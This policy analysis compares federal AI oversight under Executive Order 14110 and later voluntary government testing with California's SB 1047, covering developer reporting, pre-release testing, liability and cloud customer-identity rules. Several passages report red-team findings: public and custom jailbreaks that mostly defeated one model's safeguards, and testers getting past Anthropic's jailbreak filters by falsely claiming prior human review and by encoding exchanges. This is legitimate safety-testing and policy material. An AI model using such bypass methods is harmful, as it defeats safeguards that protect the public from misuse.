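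The two sets of requirements could still have conflicted in a milder way, by making developers less candid. The Bureau collected reports to study the industry, whereas California's Attorney General could have sued a developer over what its filings revealed. A company's lawyers would probably have written both sets of documents with that risk in mind.

Section 705 guards against duplication by requiring officials to make sure, before they use it, that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. Under the 2015 rule, the data must also be available to the Bureau, so records that another agency holds but will not share do not count. If SB 1047 had become law, the Bureau might have had to check whether California's filings already contained some of the data it wanted, though a redacted protocol would rarely have been enough.

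### Whether the Defense Production Act could support the reports

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports and records from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003, Congress specified that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

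In its Federal Register notice, the Bureau tried to connect each part of an AI report to defence. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and the Bureau expected them to need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive with foreign suppliers. It reasoned that the government therefore had to know which companies could build such models. The government also needed safety test results, because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security details, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly protected model. The Bureau also wanted the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, to judge whether the defence industry needed investment to counter hostile uses of AI. This last argument is the weakest, since it depends more on what an adversary might do with a model than on what American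 industry can supply.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden applied the Act too broadly. She accepts that section 705 is a plausible source for the reporting duties and that its language is broad. But she argues that the president may use it only for the Act's purpose of securing goods and services for the national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

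She argues that presidents have mainly used the Act to deal with tangible shortages. Harry Truman used it to give defence contracts priority during the Korean War, Gerald Ford to speed construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and she thinks the reports were better suited to preparing future regulation than to producing or protecting anything the military needed.

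Mehra also draws on two lines of court decisions. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court reviewing an executive order by President Clinton looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the purposes of the procurement statute behind it. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court applied the "major questions doctrine", under which courts hesitate to conclude that Congress gave an agency a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. Mehra acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to agency regulations, not executive orders. She also acknowledges that she has no specific cost figures. The Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year weakens her economic argument, although she counts the cost of delayed products and specialist staff as well.

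The text supports a fairly strong reply. Section 705 mentions reports and does not limit how often the government may ask for them. Several of the purposes that Mehra criticises, such as reducing bias and labelling AI-generated content, come from the order's opening statements of policy. The reporting provision has the narrower aim of ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Congress has also broadened the Act's definition of national defence over the years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes.

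Mehra's historical examples mostly concern the Act's powers over contracts and production, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has also used the reporting power on its own. Its 2015 rule allows surveys of businesses, universities and nonprofits, including suppliers several transactions removed from the product being studied. These organisations may have to answer questions about research, finances and business strategy. The Bureau cites section 705 when it tells them that they must respond.

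These precedents give the January 2024 survey of AI companies a firmer legal basis than the proposed rule's quarterly reports would have had. The 2015 rule describes studies of particular industries that other government agencies have requested. The AI rule would have created a permanent duty to answer the Bureau's questions on an open-ended list of subjects. That duty fits less well with Section 705, which requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin.

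The disagreement is partly about how a president justifies requiring the reports. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if its purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order could have covered some of the same information as Biden's order.

### How long each duty could last

Trump only had to sign a revocation to end the order's reporting duties, less than 15 months after Biden created them. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and invite comments first. The Bureau's draft regulation also cited the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation as authority, so it did not depend on Biden's order alone.

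The Act is temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a defence law passed in December 2025 moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026.

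The reporting power might survive the Act's expiry, because section 705 provides that it lasts for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from the expiry date, so a company might dispute a demand made after a lapse. The government would also have to show why it still needed the information when much of the Act had expired.

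If Newsom had signed SB 1047, only another statute or a successful court challenge could have ended its filing duties. A challenger might have argued that the bill violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law. The bill's provisions were severable, so a court could have struck down the duty to publish protocols and kept the duty to report incidents.

SB 1047's reporting duties could have weakened even without a repeal. The bill allowed the Attorney General to sue over missing or inadequate filings but did not require it, so an Attorney General who opposed the law could have left it largely unenforced.

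## Voluntary federal testing and California's mandatory safety duties

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of red-team tests on their models, but it set no safety level that a model had to reach. The federal government also tested some models itself, with the developers' agreement. On testing, the federal approach and SB 1047 mostly complemented each other. Federal testers could evaluate a model but had no power over its developer. SB 1047 would have given California that power, while leaving developers to test their own models.

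### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, the day SB 1047 passed its final vote in the California Senate, the AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Government noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) that the announcement came during a growing push for AI regulation that included the California bill.

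Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two parties intend to work together but is usually not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements.

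NIST described the testing as building on the executive order and on voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the Biden administration. Neither gave the institute the power to demand a model from a company that had not signed an agreement, make a company wait for the results, or block the release of a model that did badly. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

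### The first published tests

The American and British institutes published two joint evaluations in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December, about two weeks after o1's release. Both developers received the findings before release, but the public did not. OpenAI's own safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the institutes' tests but not their results.

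The institutes tested both models on biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards, but not o1's. Some tests were sets of questions, and in others the model acted as an agent. In the agent tests, software gave the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far, and the model proposed its next action. The software carried out that action in an isolated virtual environment, added the result to the record and repeated the process until the model finished or ran out of steps.

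The institutes compared each model with existing ones to judge how much it added to what people could already use. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
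| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American cybersecurity challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error on Sonnet's score is about seven points. The clearest difference favoured o1, which solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. NIST also warned that o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

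Scores from the two rounds are not directly comparable either. The Sonnet evaluation included all four models that o1 was later compared with, and the best score it reported on the British apprentice-level challenges was 36 per cent. A month later, one of those four models scored 46 per cent. Either the British institute had not run that model on those challenges the first time, or it had changed how it ran or scored them.

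The American institute tested Sonnet's biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most types of question without tools, but it did better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use bioinformatics software. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model.

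The American institute tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British institute used its own jailbreaks as well as public ones, and could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that developers may have defences against misuse beyond those built into the model.

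US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat their test results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a pre-release version for a limited time, in only a few areas. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it, so a determined user with more money might get the model to do more. The institutes set no pass mark for their tests.

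### Duties before training

The enrolled text of SB 1047 required the developer to first put in place reasonable cybersecurity, including protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services.

Next, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. This requirement did not cover copies in other people's hands, including those made from published weights. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure that depended on the model.

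The third requirement was the safety and security protocol. Its testing procedure had to cover fine-tuning and other changes people might make after training, such as removing the model's safeguards or connecting it to new tools. Senior staff had to make sure employees and contractors followed the protocol, and the developer had to review it every year. The developer also had a general duty to take reasonable care over other appropriate measures, which covered risks that the specific requirements missed.

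### Duties before release

Before release, a developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
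- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other covered models did not count as an alternative source, so a developer could not have excused dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's covered model gave them too.

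The developer also had to keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and federal tests would have been hard to use for this purpose. The British institute had developed 32 of its 47 cybersecurity challenges privately, and a developer that saw only its scores could not have documented those challenges in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Developers would therefore have needed their own tests, even after a thorough federal evaluation.

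The last two steps were to take reasonable care to implement safeguards and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to it. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

These duties could have applied well before a public launch. They covered any use that was not exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so a company would have had to fulfill them before using a new model in its own business. Giving federal testers access to the model would presumably have counted as evaluation, so a developer could have had the federal findings when it made its own assessment.

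Under SB 1047, a model's safeguards could fail without the release ban applying, as the upgraded Sonnet illustrates. Sonnet was probably too small for the bill to cover, since Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well below 10²⁶ operations. For a covered model, the developer would have had to consider both successful jailbreaks and what the model could do once its safeguards failed. Sonnet's scores were mostly close to those of models already on the market.

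### Liability and penalties

Under the bill, developers would have been liable for a critical harm involving their models only if the Attorney General showed a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care. The largest civil penalties were capped at 10 per cent of training compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. They applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that also involved actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. The harm could be far smaller than a critical harm, because the penalty clause set no minimum amount of damage. If poor security let a thief copy a model's weights, the Attorney General could have argued that the theft was enough, even if nobody had yet used the model to hurt anyone.

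The bill also allowed the Attorney General to seek monetary and punitive damages, which the percentage caps did not limit. A developer could not shift its liability to customers by contract, and a court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves unreasonably to avoid liability. The bill left other laws in place, so an injured person could still have sued for negligence.

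### A developer with good federal results

Suppose that SB 1047 had become law and that Alder, the imaginary developer, spent $139 million on computing power for a model. The federal institute tests the model for three weeks and finds that it is about as good at hacking as rival models and that several public jailbreaks defeat its safeguards. Alder receives both findings, adds a filter to block the jailbreaks and releases the model. Eight months later, criminals use a new jailbreak to obtain precise instructions for an attack on a regional power grid, and the attack causes $600 million of damage.

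This would be a critical harm unless the criminals could reasonably have found the same information in public sources. The favourable comparison with rival models would not help Alder here if those were also covered models. But the size of the damage would not prove that Alder broke the law. The Attorney General would still have to show, for instance, that Alder took too little care over its safeguards and that this led to the attack. A late compliance statement would also be a violation, but it would not have contributed to the damage.

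To decide whether Alder had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the four factors in section 22606(b), which were "relevant but not conclusive".

The federal result would prove little about the quality of Alder's safety protocol, because the institute tested a model and not Alder's procedures. The protocol's call for outside testing might count in Alder's favour, but a court would still want to know how the protocol addressed undiscovered jailbreaks.

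The second factor was whether Alder had followed its protocol. The effect of the federal findings on this factor would depend on what Alder had promised. If the protocol required new tests after any change to the safeguards, and Alder released the model without testing the new filter, the findings would help the Attorney General by showing exactly when Alder learned of the problem and what it should have done next.

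The third factor compared Alder's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The institute's comparisons would help little here because they covered the models' abilities rather than the developers' protocols. But if most other leading developers submitted their models for federal testing, Alder could show that it had met the industry's usual standard, and a developer that had refused testing would look worse.

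Federal testing would help Alder most on the fourth factor, how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk. Alder had let independent experts look for dangers and had acted on what they found. But the institute had three weeks, compared with the criminals' eight months, and never saw the filter they got past. A court could reasonably expect Alder to have kept testing after release, particularly since the bill required it to reassess its safeguards every year.

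The result could help or harm Alder, depending on what it did with the findings. If the court found that a first violation had caused the damage, the civil penalty could reach $13.9 million, about 2 per cent of the loss. The Attorney General's claim for monetary damages could be much larger.

### Federal testing since 2025

The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, has kept its voluntary approach and works with more companies. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

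The testing has become more thorough since 2024. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. But NIST still describes any resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements".

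Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second route for pre-release review. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first release to partners, which may come well before the public launch.

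An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. The White House had postponed the signing after companies raised concerns about overregulation. The final order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for developing or releasing a model.

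The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order's cyber benchmark does not cover the biological and other weapons on California's list of critical harms. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer could not have used it to produce the repeatable test records that SB 1047 required.

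On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter imposing the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

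The department acted under export controls, which limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, so Executive Order 14409's ban on licensing did not prevent the action. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the directive. SB 1047 would also have let California keep a model from the public, but under a published standard, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court.

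The most recent federal step was again voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). SB 1047 would also have required an outside auditor, but it would have required a public version of the audit report and allowed lawsuits as well.

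### Evidence that voluntary testing changed a release

The best-documented effects of voluntary testing are on safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both bodies attacked the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before and after the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4. The testers found they could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, by encoding the exchanges so that the filters did not recognise them. Anthropic fixed the first problem and restructured its safeguards in response to the second.

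This is good evidence that government testers found weaknesses Anthropic had missed, although it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that the partnership works. Anthropic does not claim that the findings delayed or stopped a release, and NIST does not report that Anthropic held back the upgraded Sonnet after learning that most of the public jailbreaks worked.

OpenAI changed a release at the government's request. In June 2026 it showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities, and they asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* confirms that the company agreed and told the government about the partners' participation before releasing the models more widely. It does not attribute the request to a test result. The case shows that the government can influence a launch without a legal mandate, at least when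 the company is willing and the request is for a short delay.

### Whether mandatory duties would weaken cooperation

One argument against laws like SB 1047 is that companies share less with testers when the results could be used against them in a lawsuit. Anthropic gave government testers unprotected models, details of how its safeguards worked, a list of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its filters. It says this access helped them find more complex weaknesses. A company under SB 1047 might have hesitated to share as much. In the Alder example, the federal findings would have proved that the company knew about the jailbreaks before release, so its lawyers might have preferred that it not learn about them.

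But avoiding the tests would also have carried legal risk. The reasonable-care factors favoured developers that investigated thoroughly, and a company that turned down an available federal test would have had to explain why. The bill also required developers to run their own tests, so a company could not have complied while remaining ignorant of its models' risks. The greater danger was probably that companies would give federal testers shallower access and be more careful about what they put in writing, rather than refuse testing altogether.

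Experience since 2024 suggests that state duties and voluntary federal testing can coexist. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements while SB 1047 was close to passing, and the prospect of a mandate may have made a voluntary arrangement more attractive. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs four months after SB 53 took effect. Those later agreements are only weak evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 does not prohibit the release of dangerous models.

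Voluntary cooperation can also fail even without a new mandate. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though the two had worked together before. SB 1047 would not have guaranteed such access, because it required developers to assess their models and hire outside auditors but not to give any government's testers a model before release.

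## Customer checks for large computing clusters

A developer that evaded the reporting and testing rules would still need computing power to train its model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and lasts for weeks. Few companies own that many, so the others have to rent them. A seller of computing power can therefore notice a large unreported training run if it knows who its customer is.

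The federal government and California both drew up know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to identify their customers and keep records about them, as banks do. The federal proposal covered foreign customers regardless of how much they bought, while SB 1047 covered customers of any nationality, but only if they used enough computing power to train a covered model.

### From hackers to training runs

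The federal rule began as a measure against hackers. Trump (2021) wrote in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Executive Order 13984) that foreign hackers rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from American providers and rent it to others, made the hackers harder to trace. Trump signed the order on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, and gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of foreign customers. These providers rent out basic resources, such as processing and storage, on which customers run software of their choice.

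Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it had not proposed a rule when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two years later. The order's Sections 4.2(c) and (d) extended the plan to foreign training runs for large models that could help with cyberattacks, and to the customers of foreign resellers. Until Commerce chose its own test, the order covered a model if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a computing cluster above the order's threshold. Foreign resellers would have to report such training runs to their American suppliers, which would pass the reports on to Commerce.

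Both sections relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. In April 2015, Barack Obama had declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, Biden described the new checks as additional steps to deal with that emergency. The choice of this law helps explain why the federal checks concentrated on foreign customers.

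### The proposed cloud rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (29 January 2024) combined the requirements of both orders in one proposed rule. Every American provider would have needed a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and phone number, and verify the customer's identity. It would also have had to record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. Trump's order had also called for national identification numbers, but Commerce left them out because public comments persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

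The checks extended to a customer's "beneficial owners", the individuals who owned at least 25 per cent of it or exercised substantial control over it. An account was exempt only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. The rule had no minimum purchase and included trial offers, so it would have covered a free account held by a student abroad as well as a $100 million training run.

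Providers would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run, and wilfully ignoring the signs of one would have counted as knowing about it. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the customer's measures to protect the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign firm partly by giving it cloud credits. The company would have had to file a report if it had reason to believe that the firm would use the credits for such a training run.

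The proposal set no minimum model size. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

Foreign resellers would have needed identification programs that met the same standard. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a faulty program would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce could have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in countries where many customers used American servers for cyberattacks. Providers with good programs for preventing abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the requirement to report training runs.

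The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments until 29 April 2024 and expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule. It does not appear to have published one. frtracker.app's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated record of the proposal, showed no matching final rule in February 2026. This is weak evidence, because the tracker had not yet retrieved the proposal's text. If the tracker is right, no provider has ever had to comply with the rule. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 cancelled the instructions on training runs and resellers, but did not by itself revoke his own 2021 order, which covers identity checks on a provider's direct customers.

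### What section 22604 required

Section 22604 of the California Legislature's enrolled text applied to any person or private organisation that operated a computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to have written procedures to:

- collect the customer's identity, contact information, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
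- keep the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the cluster, with dates and times
- keep appropriate records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models

The duty to check a customer depended on how much computing power the customer used, whatever the purpose. A company that simulated the climate or ran a finished chatbot for millions of people might use 10²⁶ operations without training anything, and the operator would have had to ask what they were for. The bill set no period over which to add up a customer's use, so a steady customer might have reached the total after a year or two. The threshold may also have been lower than 10²⁶. SB 1047 treated a heavily fine-tuned model as a new covered model, so 3 × 10²⁵ operations could have been enough if they cost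 more than $10 million.

The checks were fairly light. The bill expressly required the operator to validate a customer's information only if the customer repeatedly used that much computing power. The operator had to be able to shut the customer down, but section 22604 did not say when it should. The operator also did not have to turn away a customer that planned to train a covered model or notify the state, so the Attorney General would have needed some other reason to request the records, such as a safety incident or a tip from an employee.

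According to the law firm Foley, an earlier version of the bill, from July 2024, also required cluster operators to publish a uniform price schedule and prohibited unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access. The enrolled version of the chapter does not contain these rules.

### The size of a computing cluster

The order and the bill defined a computing cluster in nearly the same way, as a set of machines that could train AI, had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and were linked by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The links could be "transitive", meaning that if machine A is connected to B and B to C, A and C belong to the same cluster. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

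Real training is slower because chips don't sustain their theoretical maximum speed. Suppose each chip has a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second but sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, the speed in the earlier cost example. A cluster then needs 100,000 chips to reach the threshold, and the run takes about a month.

| Chips | Theoretical maximum (operations per second) | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations | Meets the speed threshold? |
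|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 29 | Yes |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 58 | No |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 116 | No |

The lower rows show a gap in both sets of rules. A seller with 50,000 of these chips could rent them to a customer for two months, long enough to train a covered model, without operating a computing cluster as California defined it. The order's interim test for foreign training runs would not have covered this rental either, because it applied only to models trained on a cluster above the threshold. OpenAI reportedly spent longer than two months, 90 to 100 days, training GPT-4. Commerce could have closed the federal gap when it set its technical conditions, but California's agency had no such power over clusters.

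Neither definition specified the numerical precision of the operations. Many AI chips work faster with less precise numbers, so the same cluster might have been above or below the threshold depending on which of the manufacturer's speed figures the operator used.

The main difference was that the executive order required all the machines to be in a single data centre. If a provider linked two neighbouring data centres of 60,000 chips each with a fast enough network, they would have a combined theoretical maximum of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and California would have counted them as one cluster. The order would have treated each as a separate set of machines below the threshold. The California definition was better suited to training runs spread over several buildings, although a provider could have argued that a link between distant sites was not "data center networking".

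### Three customers

Suppose both rules are in force and Cedar, an imaginary American cloud provider, has 100,000 of these chips in one data centre. Three customers each want to train a model using just over 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of $139 million.

Both rules apply to the first customer, a foreign firm that buys directly from Cedar. Cedar has to verify the identities of the firm and its beneficial owners before opening the account, and report the training run to Commerce within 15 days. California also requires Cedar to ask about the firm's business purpose and to be able to shut down the firm's computing. Cedar can keep the firm's name, contact information, payment details and IP addresses in one file that meets both governments' requirements.

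The second customer is a California start-up. If its beneficial owners are all US persons, the federal rule only requires Cedar to establish that fact. Only California requires Cedar to keep records of the start-up's purchase and assess whether it plans to train a covered model. Under the order's reporting duty for developers, the start-up itself would have to report to the federal government. If it failed to do so, Cedar would have no federal duty to report it.

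The result changes if an investor living in Paris, who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, owns 30 per cent of the start-up. Cedar then has to verify her identity because she is a foreign beneficial owner. It is less clear whether Cedar also has to report the training run. The proposal covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and the start-up is not a foreign person, but the proposal also requires reports to include the name of a customer's foreign beneficial owner.

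The third customer is a foreign firm that buys Cedar's computing power through a foreign reseller. Under the federal rule, the reseller has to verify the firm's identity and report the training run to Cedar within 15 days, and Cedar has to send the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

Section 22604 of SB 1047 did not mention resellers. If a reseller bought computing time from a cluster operator, the reseller would be the customer, so the operator would collect the reseller's details and ask about its business purpose. An honest answer might reveal that another company planned to train a model, but the bill did not clearly require the operator to identify that company. The reseller could argue that it had no duty to check either, because it did not operate the cluster.

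### Where the rules overlapped

The table compares the duties of a provider whose cluster met California's definition.

| Duty | Federal proposal | SB 1047 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect identity, contact and payment details | All foreign customers | Customers using enough computing power for a covered model | Duplicated for large foreign customers |
| Record IP addresses | Same | Same | Duplicated for large foreign customers |
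| Watch for large training runs | Foreign customers | All customers above the trigger | Duplicated for large foreign customers |
| Identify beneficial owners | Yes | No | Federal only |
| Report training runs to the government | Within 15 days | No | Federal only |
| Require checks by foreign resellers | Yes | No | Federal only |
| Ask for the business purpose | No | Yes | State only |
| Be able to shut down a customer's computing | No general duty | Yes | State only |
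| Keep records | Two years after the account closes or its last use | Seven years | Duplicated, but longer in California |

The two rules therefore complemented each other more than they overlapped. Only the state rule would have covered most American customers, while only the federal rule dealt with resellers and required reports to the government without a prior request.

A large provider would have risked far heavier penalties for a federal violation than for a state one. SB 1047 capped fines for cluster operators at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. California's Attorney General could also have sought damages and a court order. The federal civil penalty could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the $139 million training run, the maximum would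 be $278 million, more than 5,000 times California's maximum for a first violation. A wilful federal violation could also lead to a $1 million fine or, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

Cedar could have obeyed both rules. Keeping its records for seven years would have satisfied the federal minimum of two. The federal proposal required providers to protect customer records from third parties but allowed lawful access, which would ordinarily include a valid state request. California let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual employee's but did not require this, so Cedar could still have collected the names of foreign owners for Commerce.

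### Objections over privacy, cost and federal law

Commerce received comments on customer checks in 2021, before the AI provisions existed. Most commenters who discussed the identity checks expected them to be expensive. Some predicted that skilled hackers would evade them, and others wanted any data collection to comply with the European Union's and California's privacy laws. Many commenters, however, supported record-keeping across a broad range of services.

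Commerce responded by letting each provider design a program to suit its size and risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that privacy laws either did not protect the information it wanted or had exceptions that let providers collect it. The bureau did not have a complete answer to evasion, a weakness SB 1047 would have shared. A determined customer could use a false identity or split a training run among several providers, each of which would see only part of it.

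The privacy objection also applies to section 22604, since seven years of payment details and access records could reveal a lot about a customer's work. Section 22604(c) partly addressed this by letting operators use corporate contact details and set other reasonable requirements to avoid collecting personal information they would not otherwise hold. Operators would still have had to keep payment details and IP addresses. But very few individuals spend tens of millions of dollars on computing power, so the state rule would have intruded on far fewer people than the federal one, which covered every foreign account holder.

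SB 1047's requirement that operators provide records "upon request" could have conflicted with the federal Stored Communications Act. The act generally prohibits companies that provide computing services to the public from giving customer records to a government unless an exception applies, such as consent or a valid subpoena. If the Attorney General had asked for a customer's payment details in an ordinary letter, the operator might have had to break one law to comply with the other. A subpoena would probably have solved the problem, because the federal act allows governments to use one to obtain names, payment details and network addresses. A court could also have read the bill to exclude protected customer data, because it required only "appropriate records" of the operator's own actions.

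Under section 22609, the sponsors' general safeguard, the chapter did not apply where federal law preempted it. This would have protected an operator from having to break federal law, but a court might first have had to decide whether the two laws conflicted.

SB 53 did not keep SB 1047's customer checks. Its safety duties apply to frontier developers, and it does not require cloud providers to identify their customers, keep records of their computing or be able to shut that computing down. Neither SB 53 nor the unfinished federal rule requires a provider to identify a developer that rents chips and ignores SB 53.

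## Technical capacity in Sacramento and Washington

Reports, test results and customer records help a government only if its staff can interpret them. In 2024 the federal AI Safety Institute could test a frontier model but had no power over the company that made it. An earlier version of SB 1047 would have created a California office with legal duties but no laboratory. Legislators removed the office from the bill two weeks before the Assembly passed it.

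### The Frontier Model Division as first planned

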